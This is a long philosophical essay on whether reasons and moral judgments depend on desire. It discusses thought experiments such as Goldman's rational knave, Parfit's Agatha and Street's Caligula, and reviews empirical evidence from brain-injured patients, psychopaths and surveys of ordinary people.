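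In his account of self-control, Smith imagines an agent who pinches himself when what he most wants to do differs from what he believes he has most reason to do, and the pain changes what he most wants. The pinch may come from a desire to be rational, but Smith allows that it may be a mere reflex triggered by a belief. He also thinks that someone who has lost the desire not to interfere could use self-control to regain it. If a belief could trigger this by reflex too, it could give someone a desire that did not derive from any earlier desire. This would fit Nagel's explanation of the voter, though she still could not act without a desire.

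### Moved by moral considerations alone

We might say that moral considerations alone led the voter to switch. What this means depends on the explanation:

| What explains the switch | What "moral considerations alone" means |
|---|---|
| The belief by itself | Her moral belief moves her, and no desire is involved |
| A desire that the belief produces | A desire moves her, but it comes from her moral belief and not from an earlier desire |
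| A besire | Her judgment is also the state that moves her |
| A standing desire to do what is right | Her only motive is to do what is right, and she has no selfish or other non-moral motive |
| Howard's third desire | The features that make the vote right move her, whether or not she thinks of it as right |

Reasons internalism is compatible with all of these accounts of what moves her. A person's motivational set, in Williams's sense, includes dispositions of every kind, so hers can include a disposition to be moved by moral belief or to form new desires in response to it. Internalists add only that the plight of the homeless gives her a reason to vote for the social democrats because a sound deliberative route leads from her existing dispositions to that vote. Her friend's arguments must provide such a route, not just clever rhetoric.

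Gregory's view is harder to combine with internalism. On this view, the voter's desire to vote for the social democrats is the same thing as her belief that she has a reason to. An internalist who says that she has a reason because she has this desire is therefore saying that she has a reason because she believes she has one. Williams excludes desires that rest on false beliefs, but that does not help here, because whether her belief is true is the question the internalist is trying to answer.

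Reasons internalism also excludes a stronger claim, that the plight of the homeless would be a reason for the voter even if none of her motives could respond to it. In his reply to Korsgaard, Williams counted whatever would move every rational person as an internal reason. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, objects that this conflates two meanings of "internal". A reason might be internal because it can engage some motive the person has, or because it would not be a reason for her without that motive. If every rational person cared about the homeless, their plight could move any rational voter. But it might still be a reason for a voter who did not care, and her indifference would be irrational. That reason would be external in the sense that matters to Williams, because it would not depend on her having the motive.

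## The rational knave: does a moral reason apply to someone without moral concern?

The voter already had motives that a moral argument could engage. Suppose someone has no such motives. A dying man gives his neighbour £20,000 in cash and asks him to pass it on to his housekeeper, who is about to lose her flat. The neighbour promises to do so. Nobody else knows about the money, and the housekeeper isn't expecting any. The neighbour keeps the money because he wants a boat.

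Philosophers call someone like this a knave, after the "sensible knave" Hume described in 1751. Hume's knave is generally honest but takes advantage of the safe exceptions. The neighbour knows what eviction will be like for the housekeeper and can picture it vividly. He is right that nobody will find out. His desires fit together well, and he will never feel guilty. He may love his wife and enjoy his friends' company, but he has no moral concern, and his other concerns do not extend to the housekeeper. Does he have any reason to give her the money?

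### A reason that exists but that the knave does not have

Goldman argues at length that the knave is rational. By his standard, people are irrational only if they defeat their own central concerns, and keeping the money defeats none of the knave's. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that desire-based theories seem to give people too many reasons, such as reasons to indulge pointless whims, and too few, because people who don't care about morality or their own future seem to have no reason to act morally or protect that future. Goldman tries to solve the first problem but accepts the second.

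He can still say that there is a moral reason to hand over the money. *Reason Internalism* distinguishes between there *being* a reason and a person's *having* it. The housekeeper's need is a moral reason to give her the money, which a morally minded neighbour would have but the knave does not. Sinclair's *Review of Alan H. Goldman Reasons from Within* notes the surprising consequence that there can be reasons no one has. If a disease destroyed everybody's moral concern, there would still be moral reasons to prevent suffering, but nobody would have them.

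A comparison with chess makes this sound less odd coming from an internalist. If a game stands unfinished in a house where nobody plays, there may still be a chess reason to move the bishop, because the move would force checkmate, and that fact would motivate any rational person who wanted to win. Read in the same way, "there is a moral reason to give her the money" means roughly that the housekeeper's need would motivate any morally minded rational person.

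If this is what Goldman means, such reasons are very common. There is also a cruel reason to keep the money, since the housekeeper's distress would motivate a rational person who enjoyed it. The knave has neither the moral reason nor the cruel one, so the existence of a moral reason is only a weak argument for him to be honest.

Goldman accepts that a moral reason can exist without a desire. But people who ask whether it can usually want to know whether the reason applies to someone like the knave, and Goldman thinks it doesn't. Separating the two questions clarifies his answer but doesn't support it. Someone who thinks the housekeeper's need counts against what the knave is doing will say that the knave has the reason and ignores it. To show that this is a mistake, Goldman needs his account of rationality and his arguments against objective values.

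The distinction does help him explain why it sounds right to say that there is a reason not to keep the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Finlay, that what counts as a reason depends on the concerns that matter in the conversation. When compassionate people discuss a sadist, they can truly say that his victim's pain is a reason for him to stop. On this view, critics can even say that the knave *has* a reason, but the knave can ignore it without being irrational.

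Many people want to accuse the knave of failing to understand something. Goldman thinks the accusation merely reflects "a desire to condemn such characters as thoroughly as possible". He may be right about the motive, but an accusation made from that motive can still be true. It is also doubtful that calling the knave irrational condemns him more thoroughly, since we tend to pity people who reason badly and to be angry with those who know what they are doing.

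Real knaves may be rare, but Goldman's view has a similar implication for ordinary people. He ties the strength of a person's reasons to how central the relevant concerns are to that person, so someone who cared only a little about honesty and badly wanted a boat might have more reason to keep the money than to hand it over.

### Ronnie, Bradley and reasons that any desire would serve

Mark Schroeder agrees with Goldman that desires explain reasons, but he tries to show that everyone has moral reasons anyway. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he begins with Ronnie and Bradley, who have heard there will be dancing at a party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. Schroeder proposes that desires explain all reasons, including those that Ronnie and Bradley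 share. If their friend Katie needs help, each of them has a reason to help her, whatever he wants.

On Schroeder's theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote an object of one of his desires. An action promotes an outcome if it makes that outcome even slightly more likely, so some actions might serve any desire. Having true beliefs is a plausible example, because people who are right about the facts are a little more likely to get whatever they want. If helping people in need also served any desire, everyone would have a reason to do it, and nobody would lose that reason by losing a particular desire.

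It may seem insulting to the housekeeper if the knave has a reason to help her only because doing so would somehow help him get a boat. Schroeder can reply that the reason is still her need, and that the knave's desire for a boat is only a background condition. Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, explains that Schroeder rejects the assumption that whatever helps to make a fact a reason must be part of the reason.

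Schroeder thinks a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is *correct* to give it, and that the standard of correctness is the same for everyone. On his view, the weight doesn't vary with the strength of the desire behind the reason or with how well the action promotes what the person wants. So the knave might have a very weighty reason to hand over the money, even though helping her would do little for his chances of getting a boat.

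However, it seems unlikely that honesty serves every possible desire. The encyclopedia suggests two counterexamples: keeping a promise to someone who cannot retaliate, and confessing to a crime for which a court has already convicted someone else. The knave made his promise to a man who is now dead. Giving away £20,000 might bring him some unexpected benefit, and he has many desires that it could serve. But if a man wanted only a boat, giving the money away would seem just to make him less likely to get one.

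Schroeder's account of weight also supports internalism less than it seems to. Desires determine whether a person has a reason, but the weight of that reason depends on a standard that does not vary with those desires. An externalist who cared mainly about whether the knave ought to hand over the money might readily accept this.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. If he was right, the knave's desires must be less coherent than they seem, since he already has the relevant information. Smith's demanding standard of coherence may require people to acquire a general desire because it unifies and makes sense of their more specific ones. The knave wants his wife and friends to be safe, and perhaps his desires would be more unified if he wanted everyone to be safe.

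Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument has often produced agreement, for example about slavery. He thought the best explanation might be that rational people were gradually discovering the same truths about what to want. He also discussed a successful criminal who claims he has reason to get rich no matter how much he harms others. Nearly everyone disagrees with the criminal, and Smith accused him of intellectual arrogance for not taking their arguments seriously.

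A knave can avoid this charge by listening carefully. He might agree that wanting everyone to be safe would make his desires more unified, and still see no need to want it, just as someone can love his own garden without wanting all gardens to flourish. It is unclear what mistake he would be making.

Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of what reasons are but denies that people's desires would converge. He thinks what people want once they are informed and have resolved conflicts among their desires depends on what they wanted at the start. Historical agreement doesn't show otherwise, because most people start with similar sympathies, which the knave lacks. Smith himself no longer relies on the argument.

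### From wanting a boat to valuing people

Korsgaard tries to show that the knave is committed to morality by the way he decides to do anything at all. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, quotes her remark that people can step back from an impulse and ask, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

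1. The knave can ask whether his desire for a boat is really a reason to buy one.
2. To answer yes, he must rely on some description under which he values himself, such as "sailor" or "husband". Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*.
3. He needs practical identities only because he is a reflective being who cannot act without reasons. So in treating any of them as a source of reasons, he is valuing his own humanity.
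4. Reasons are essentially public and cannot have force for only one person. So he must value the housekeeper's humanity too.

If this works, everyone has a decisive reason to treat other people as ends in themselves, and the knave contradicts himself when he ignores the housekeeper.

The third step is doubtful, since people can value things without valuing everything they need in order to do so. The knave needs oxygen to value anything, for example, but he does not have to value oxygen. Most critics, however, concentrate on the fourth step. Korsgaard compares reasons with the meanings of words, which speakers have to share. If the housekeeper cried out to the knave, he could not hear her words as mere noise, and Korsgaard thinks that understanding them already involves giving them some force as reasons. Yet a chess player can understand why her opponent has a reason to take her queen without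 having any reason to help him do it. The knave could likewise understand the housekeeper's reasons without having any reason to help her.

Julia Markovits reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral Reason* (2014) while remaining an internalist. She starts from the knave's assumption that the boat is worth having. The encyclopedia reports her claim that practical reasoning has no counterpart to foundational beliefs, which support other beliefs without needing support themselves. So the knave cannot just say that the boat is obviously worth having. Markovits thinks his best answer is that it is worth having because he, a rational being, has made it his goal. But then he must have value that can make his goals worth pursuing. The housekeeper is a rational being too, so it would be arbitrary for him to deny that she has the same value. If that is right, a sound deliberative route leads from wanting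 a boat to respecting the housekeeper, and he has an internal reason to give her the money.

Goldman would reject Markovits's argument at its first step. He thinks that people need no reasons for their deepest concerns, so the knave can love sailing without believing that anything makes it worthwhile. If the knave never assumes that his goals have a value that needs explaining, the argument doesn't apply to him. This attitude seems coherent, though perhaps unusual, because people tend to think that what they care about most is worth caring about.

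Velleman also bases reasons on the nature of agency, but he assumes much less. In his view, people are agents because they are inclined to act in ways they understand. It is easier to believe that everyone has this inclination, but it does not seem to help the housekeeper, because the knave understands very well what he is doing.

### Wrong without a reason, or not wrong at all

Philippa Foot's 1972 article, "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives", compares morality with etiquette. One rule of etiquette was that people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applied even to those who thought it silly, but they may have had no reason to obey it. Foot argued that morality could be similar. It is wrong for the knave to keep the money, whatever his desires, but if he cares about neither the housekeeper nor honesty, he may have no reason not to. On Foot's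 view, we can call him a villain but not irrational.

Foot knew that morality feels inescapable in a way that etiquette does not. She suspected that this feeling came from how strictly people teach morality. She compared moral people to volunteers in an army, who can be devoted to their cause even though nobody conscripted them. She later changed her mind and argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that acting well is part of practical rationality.

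Her earlier position is close to Goldman's, but he adds that there is a moral reason which the knave lacks. Both have to explain why wrongness matters if it need not give the wrongdoer a reason. They can say that it matters to people who care about others, and these people have good reason to stop the knave. I think this is a better answer than critics often allow, but it offers the housekeeper no argument that ought to persuade him.

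J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce think that Foot gives up something essential to morality. When people say that the knave must not keep the money, they mean that he has a reason not to keep it even if he does not care about morality, not just that he would be breaking a rule. Joyce illustrates the difference with Celadus, a man forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules forbid him to throw sand in his opponent's eyes, but throwing sand may be his only chance of surviving. Joyce says the rules give Celadus an institutional reason not to throw sand, but not a genuine one.

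Mackie and Joyce conclude that ordinary moral claims are false because such claims presuppose a kind of genuine reason that does not exist. On their view, it is true neither that the knave acts wrongly nor that he has a moral right to the money. Error theorists can still dislike what he does and try to prevent it. Joyce recommends that we keep talking about right and wrong as a useful fiction.

This conclusion depends heavily on what ordinary people mean. If they learned that nothing gives the knave an inescapable reason, they might well still call him dishonest and his act wrong. It would then be more natural to say they had held a false theory about morality than that all their moral claims were false.

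### Future agony and learning Hebrew

Externalists have stronger cases outside morality. One is the traveller who does not yet care that he will need Hebrew in six months. Parfit's case is more extreme. In the version in *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism*, Agatha is fully informed and makes no mistakes in reasoning, but has no desire to avoid future agony. Subjectivists seem to have to say that she has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thinks she obviously does, and concludes that subjectivism is false.

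Goldman must side with the subjectivists here, since he denies that reason requires people to care about their own future. Sobel wants to avoid this result and thinks a subjectivist can. Shemmer (2019) explains Sobel's proposal in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. People by definition dislike agony while they are in it, so Agatha will have a reason to stop it when it comes. Sobel adds the principle of rationality that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to make it easier to get. The traveller will want to know Hebrew when he is in Israel, so the same principle gives him a reason to start learning it now.

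Sobel says that people serve their own concerns by following this principle. Shemmer objects that this is circular, because the dispute is about whether a person's future concerns should already count. The principle also yields too many reasons. Suppose a scholar knows that she will one day lose her intellectual interests and devote herself to getting rich, a life that does not appeal to her at all now. Sobel's principle implies that she has a reason to start helping her future self make money.

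Shemmer thinks future reasons only sometimes count now. He describes a fearless young climber who jumps from rock to rock without a rope and says he couldn't care less about spending his life in a wheelchair. The climber may be wrong about what he cares about. People often misread their own concerns, so they can have reason to adopt a policy of taking the future seriously rather than trusting what they seem to care about at the moment. This is sensible advice for a real climber, but it does not help with Agatha, because Parfit stipulates that she really does not care.

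Parfit's second argument starts from the claim that either all desires give people reasons or none do. If all did, someone who wanted to be in agony would have a reason to bring it about. Parfit finds this unacceptable, so he concludes that none do. *Beyond Objectivism and Subjectivism* replies that some desires may provide reasons and others not. Mary wants to run a marathon for its own sake, and Clyde wants to climb a mountain. It seems that Mary has a reason to run and Clyde has a reason to climb, but not the other way round, and the value of running and climbing would not explain this difference. The article therefore proposes an inclusive theory, on which some reasons come from desires and others from the value of the goal. The knave would then have a reason to buy a boat and a reason to help the housekeeper.

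This combination is attractive, but it needs a way to tell which desires count. If Mary's desire counts because running a marathon is a reasonable thing to want and agony is not, then even her reason depends heavily on objective standards. Goldman can instead test whether the desire fits with the rest of what she cares about. But a desire for agony could pass that test in a sufficiently strange person.

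Even if the externalist is right about Agatha, it does not follow that the knave has a reason to be honest. Agatha herself will suffer, whereas the knave will be happily sailing. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to connect the two cases by arguing that discounting other people's interests is arbitrary, just as discounting one's own future is. But someone can accept the claim about the future and reject the claim about other people, because Agatha's future self is still Agatha, and the housekeeper is somebody else. So cases about one's own future are a stronger objection to internalism as a general theory of reasons than to its conclusion that the knave has no reason to be honest.

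### Street's Caligula

Sharon Street, who thinks that all reasons depend on what people value, doubts that we can trust our intuitions about people like Agatha. Her 2009 article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" discusses another of Parfit's characters, who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. This sounds plainly irrational, but Street asks what he would have to be like. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises one possibility she considers. If his preferences change at midnight, when Tuesday begins, his earlier selves plot against his Tuesday self. They make sure that he has an agonising operation on Tuesday, and the Tuesday self bitterly regrets it.

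Street makes the same point about morality with an "ideally coherent Caligula", a character she takes from Allan Gibbard. His supreme aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and he has no false beliefs or conflicting values. We probably picture someone like the historical emperor. But a human tyrant usually also wants admiration, company and safety, and torturing everyone around him is a poor way to get them, so his own values would probably give him reasons to stop. An ideally coherent Caligula has no such values, and Street thinks he would be far stranger than any human being we have encountered. Once we imagine him properly, she finds it much less obvious that he is making a mistake. She accepts that he would have reason to torture people, and adds that the rest of us would have excellent reason to stop him.

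This explains well why people may be too confident about such cases. We rarely meet anyone whose own values do not count against cruelty, so we have little practice in judging someone completely unlike us. But the victims would suffer just as much however strange their torturer was. Someone who thinks that their suffering is a reason for anyone to stop may not change her mind after learning more about Caligula's psychology.

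Street's reply is also less effective in the knave's case, because he needs no supreme aim organising his whole life. He has ordinary tastes and affections, and we can easily imagine that they happen not to include the housekeeper. Goldman therefore cannot make his verdict easier to accept by pointing out how strange the case is.

### The 2026 exchange over Jurjako's theory

Some philosophers defend internalism about reasons because they think it fits better with a scientific picture of the world. Jurjako takes this approach in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024). In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2026), his reply to four critical commentaries on the book in the journal *Prolegomena*, he defends the definition that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if, in conditions where she is rational, she is disposed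 to do it on the basis of that fact.

Jurjako has a thin conception of rationality, which at its most basic is close to taking suitable means to one's ends. He rejects Korsgaard's claim that all rational people share procedures that lead them to the same reasons. On his definition, the housekeeper's need is not a reason for the knave, because the knave is not disposed to act on it, however rational he is.

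Jurjako's main complaint about externalism is that it leaves a strange coincidence unexplained. Parfit thinks truths about reasons are necessary and independent of our minds, like truths of mathematics. Yet truths about reasons concern what creatures like us should do, and the reasons supposedly come with weights that suit the practical problems we happen to face. Jurjako finds it much less surprising that our reasons reflect our concerns.

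In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026), who broadly agrees with Jurjako's conclusion, does not find this puzzling. Sun has a reason to call his mother when she is looking forward to it, but not when she is taking a nap. An externalist can say that his circumstances are contingent but that, necessarily, anyone in exactly those circumstances has a reason to call. Jurjako asks why Sun has this reason and other people don't. He thinks the natural answer is that Sun cares about his mother. If she had treated him badly and damaged his life, he might have a reason not to call.

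But that example changes how the mother behaved as well as how her son feels, so an externalist can say that her behaviour makes the difference. The externalist will likewise say that the knave has a special reason to give the housekeeper the money because he is the one who promised. The promise explains why he has this reason and a stranger doesn't, without appealing to anything he wants.

Jurjako also appeals to evolution. He thinks that if evolution can explain why people believe they should care for children and cooperate with others, we need not suppose that these beliefs correspond to facts about reasons that are independent of us. Sun replies that this argument works only against facts that are distinct from natural facts. Suppose that being wrong just *is* causing unnecessary harm. Then someone who sees a person torturing a baby believes the torture is wrong partly because it causes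 unnecessary harm, and this harm does not depend on what the observer thinks. Jurjako grants that natural facts could help explain our moral beliefs in this way, but thinks the evolutionary explanation will mainly concern our own psychology and relationships. Even if Sun is right about wrongness, his example does not show that the harm is a reason for someone who does not care about it.

Milevski (2026), in *Naturalism and Normativity*, asks how anyone can be mistaken about their reasons if their own idealised point of view sets the standard. Jurjako answers with a comparison to colour. Even if being green just means looking green to ordinary people in normal light, someone can still get a colour wrong in the dark. In the same way, people can misjudge their reasons when they are ignorant or confused. This explains ordinary errors, but the comparison is not exact. A colour-blind person can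 be wrong about green even in perfect light, because ordinary people's vision sets the standard. On Jurjako's definition, each person's own rational dispositions set the standard for that person's reasons, so a knave who is informed and rational cannot be wrong about his reasons.

Parfit raises another objection, which Tanyi discusses at length. Subjectivists like Jurjako say that people should base important decisions on informed desires. Parfit asks why information should matter unless the possible outcomes have features that give us reasons to want or avoid them. Jurjako replies that the features can give us reasons because of our concerns. The knave, for example, should find out whether the boat leaks because he wants to sail it. This seems right about the boat, and it shows that a subjectivist can explain why people should often seek information. It is less clear why the knave should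 find out about the housekeeper's prospects, which are irrelevant to anything he wants.

Reitsma thinks subjectivists can do without idealised people. On his simpler theory, a person's reasons come from his actual basic desires and a principle that he has reason to take effective means to satisfy them. Like Williams's theory, this implies that the drinker has no reason to drink the petrol, since it will not satisfy his desire for gin. Jurjako suspects the two theories are nearly the same, because Reitsma describes a person's reasons in terms of what it would be advisable to do, which already suggests a better-informed adviser. The two theories do not differ about a knave who is already well informed.

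Reitsma's other objection is that Jurjako does not adequately address the experience that makes people externalists. Nagel finds it glaringly obvious that some things matter in themselves, and a naturalist who starts by ruling this out will not persuade him. Jurjako explains the experience by saying that people perceive some situations as inviting certain actions. We see an injured person *as* needing help, and this feels like a demand from outside us even though it depends on our evolved motivations and upbringing. Reitsma asks whether this explanation commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a belief is false because of where it came from. Jurjako answers that if we can explain the feeling of authority this way, externalists should explain what further authority there is. This demand is fair, but it does not show that the feeling is misleading.

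The exchange also returns to the question that divides Foot from Mackie and Joyce. Sun argues that people have a separate concept of a *moral* reason because they want to say that some things matter regardless of what anyone cares about. If nothing matters in that way, Sun wonders why we should keep a revised concept instead of abandoning moral talk. Jurjako cites studies in which ordinary people do not clearly treat morality as objective, though Sun thinks their answers may be irrelevant. Jurjako also has a hunch, for which he knows of no direct evidence, that moral practices would survive if people stopped believing in reasons independent of anyone's mind. He expects that most people, most of the time, would still find it reasonable to follow widely shared moral norms, because they are social and have to live together. But he does not think that every rational person must, and the knave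 can benefit from other people's honesty without being honest.

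## Psychopaths, brain-injured patients and survey respondents: the evidence on judgment without motivation

The story of the knave leaves open whether he thinks it is wrong to keep the housekeeper's money. If he sincerely thinks so and is still wholly unmoved, he is an amoralist. The American philosopher David Brink used the amoralist to argue against judgment internalism in a 1989 book defending moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. Brink thinks that someone who asks the old question "Why should I be moral?" may know perfectly well what morality requires and not care, and that judgment internalists cannot take such a person seriously.

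Brink can still explain why amoralists seem to be rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that if sympathy is a deep and widely shared part of human psychology, as Hume thought, most people will want to do what they believe morality requires.

### "Wrong" in inverted commas

The standard reply, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is that the amoralist uses "wrong" only in an *inverted-commas* sense, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong". For example, an unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge he knows what he did was wrong. An atheist may say that working on the Sabbath is a sin, meaning only that believers count it as one.

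Some amoralists probably do talk like this. But suppose a woman works out, from arguments that nobody around her accepts, that eating meat is wrong, and then orders a steak without a qualm. She is not reporting what other people call wrong, because they disagree with her. A judgment internalist could say that she is only applying other people's standards more consistently than they do. That is possible, but apart from whether the judgment moves her, it is hard to see what would distinguish this from having a moral opinion of her own.

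Michael Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who applies colour words correctly with the help of a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person has the concept of red, and correct use of the word does not settle it. Discussions of imaginary amoralists tend to stall on the same question, whether using moral words correctly shows a grasp of moral concepts, so some philosophers have looked for real amoralists.

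### What a real amoralist would refute

One real person who judged an act wrong but had no motivation to avoid it would refute the stronger version of judgment internalism. The weaker version is harder to refute, because a critic would also have to show that the person was rational or, on some accounts, psychologically normal.

Adina Roskies, a philosopher and neuroscientist, argues that restricting judgment internalism to rational people can make it trivial. If being rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then rational people are moved by their judgments by definition. To avoid this, judgment internalists need a test of rationality that does not mention moral motivation, such as Goldman's test of whether people defeat their own central concerns.

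A still weaker view, *deferred internalism*, requires only that a moral judgment that fails to motivate be suitably connected with others that do. Those others might be the person's own earlier judgments or, on some versions, the judgments of other people in her community, in which case no single unmoved person could refute the view.

This kind of evidence does not bear directly on whether reasons depend on desires. Williams and an externalist about reasons could agree that a patient knew stealing was wrong and did not care, yet disagree about whether he had a reason not to steal.

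### Patients who know better and do not act on it

A patient known as EVR worked as a senior accountant for a building firm until surgeons removed a brain tumour. He still scored normally on cognitive tests, but he lost his social tact and went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* recounts that Eslinger and Damasio coined the term "acquired sociopathy" for this change. Unlike psychopaths, who never learn acceptable conduct, EVR had behaved acceptably for most of his life.

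EVR's injury was to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Roskies uses patients with this kind of damage against the stronger version of judgment internalism. She calls them walking counterexamples, and argues roughly as follows:

1. The patients reason about moral questions at a normal level and give the same answers as other people.
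2. Emotionally charged material normally makes people sweat slightly, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. These patients lack the normal response, which suggests that they are not motivated.
3. In daily life, they often fail to act as they say people should.
4. So they make moral judgments that do not move them.

The first two steps rest on evidence from very few people. Saver and Damasio's 1991 study of intact social and moral reasoning, on which Roskies draws, tested only EVR. The main skin-response study, from 1990, tested only a handful of patients. A single genuine case would refute a claim about all moral judgments, but the argument then depends heavily on describing that case correctly.

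Later research makes the first step less secure. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) found that patients are impaired in judging people who mean to do harm. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients are also unusually ready to approve of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others. But people with unusual moral opinions still have moral opinions, so these findings alone do not rule out that the patients are making moral judgments.

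The second step seems weaker. Skin responses measure arousal, and people are motivated to do many things, such as brushing their teeth, that don't arouse them. There is also evidence from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that the patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, even though they lose money by refusing. This may only reflect irritability, another known effect of the injury, but it makes it difficult to claim that the patients are indifferent to unfairness.

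That article also points out that people win or lose real money in the ultimatum game, whereas in the trolley studies they only say what someone ought to do. The difference matters because judgment internalism is most plausible for judgments about what one ought to do oneself, here and now. A patient who correctly says what a stranger in a story should do may not judge that he should do the same when he is in that situation himself.

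### Kennett and Fine's reply, and Roskies's answer

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have made three suggestions about the patients: that they lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only in inverted commas, and that they are motivated after all. In their later rejoinder to Roskies, *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, Kennett and Fine maintain that her evidence does not undermine internalism.

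The patients' behavior gives some support to the suggestion that they are motivated. People who suffer this damage early in life may become violent, but those injured as adults generally do not. Their moral judgments may still restrain them, or they may have kept their old habits. Researchers disagree about which explanation is right.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, defends her position against another critic, Michael Cholbi. Cholbi grants that the patients have moral concepts and are not speaking in inverted commas, but doubts that they believe what they say. He suggests that they may only reason hypothetically, for example that *if* enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. Roskies replies that someone who believed only this conditional could not answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" The patients answer such questions much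 as other people do.

Cholbi also suggests that the patients may say what the experimenters expect. Roskies answers that this worry applies to everyone who takes part in experiments. She adds that the patients behave inappropriately even in the laboratory, which would be odd if they were anxious to seem conventional.

She proposes that the damaged region connects moral thinking with the systems for emotion and motivation. In her view, people need the region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, which would explain why damage in childhood has worse effects. She compares the patients with people who have damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones and still believe what they remember.

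Roskies's account explains well how moral belief could survive without motivation, and it explains the patients' answers better than Cholbi's does. It does not show that the patients have no moral motivation. Roskies later called the evidence inconclusive because nobody had yet carried out the best-designed tests. Deferred internalists could also accept her account, since the patients learned what "wrong" means when their moral judgments still motivated them.

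Even if Roskies is right, the patients do not clearly threaten the weaker version of judgment internalism. EVR neglected his own interests as well as other people's. Since he presumably cared about his marriage and his savings, he was probably irrational by Goldman's standard, which makes him a poor example of the rational amoralist Goldman needs.

### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

It is unclear whether psychopaths are better candidates, although films and novels portray them as clear-headed people who know that they are doing wrong. Researchers usually identify them with a checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, lists some of the traits on it, including superficial charm, pathological lying, manipulativeness and impulsivity. What pathological liars say about their own moral beliefs is unreliable, and impulsive people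 may not be rational.

In 2002 the philosopher Shaun Nichols used evidence about psychopaths to argue against Smith's view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. If Smith were right, we would expect people with defective moral judgment to reason badly. But psychopaths seem to differ from the rest of us mainly in their emotions, particularly in how little other people's distress affects them. Zarpentine also uses psychological research on psychopaths to argue against Smith's view.

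Nichols's argument does not fit well with citing psychopaths as examples of amoralists, because it requires their moral judgment to be defective. A counterexample to judgment internalism has to be someone who makes real moral judgments, and the more defective psychopaths' judgments are, the easier it is to deny that they are real moral judgments.

Much of the evidence for a defect concerns the difference between moral and conventional rules. Even young children tend to say that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would not. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders. The other offenders drew this distinction, but the psychopaths judged breaches of convention to be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they answered this way to show how well they had learned the rules. The psychopaths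 were also less likely to mention harm to victims.

If psychopaths in earlier studies called everything wrong to make a good impression, their answers may not have shown what they understood. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) therefore gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the moral/conventional task, which reduced the incentive to call everything wrong. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although some components did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small links between psychopathy and moral judgment.

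These results weaken the claim that psychopaths lack moral concepts, but do not establish that they are amoralists, because a person could sort the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think. Psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment might also be impaired rather than absent, in which case there may be no definite answer to whether they are counterexamples.

Jesse Prinz thinks that the psychological evidence supports judgment internalism as a claim about how moral judgment actually works. He argues that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes, and that such attitudes motivate. Brain imaging suggests that people enter emotional states when they make moral judgments, and some experimenters have reported that disgust makes those judgments harsher. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that emotions might accompany moral judgments without being part of them.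 Landy and Goodwin (2015) reviewed the disgust experiments and found a small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for the tendency to publish positive results.

### Asking people about amoralists

Many judgment internalists think their view follows from what moral words mean. If they are right, competent speakers should be reluctant to say that an unmoved person thinks an act is wrong. Experiments can test this even if no amoralists exist.

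Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but does not care. Nichols asked whether John "really understands" that hurting others is morally wrong, and 85% said yes. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (2014), Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment word for word with 93 people recruited online, and only 48% said yes. In a further group of 40 American students, 50% said yes.

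The story also has flaws. John might have a slight motivation not to kill, and readers may credit him with understanding because they want to hold him responsible. And understanding that something is wrong may not be the same as thinking it wrong oneself.

In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund gave 176 people, nearly all students, several stories about a woman called Anna. She watches a television programme about a famine and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. The researchers asked whether it could be the case that Anna thinks she is morally required to give. When the story gave no further details about her, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% both when the story described Anna as mentally healthy and when it described her as depressed, 60% when she was apathetic, and 42% when she was a psychopath.

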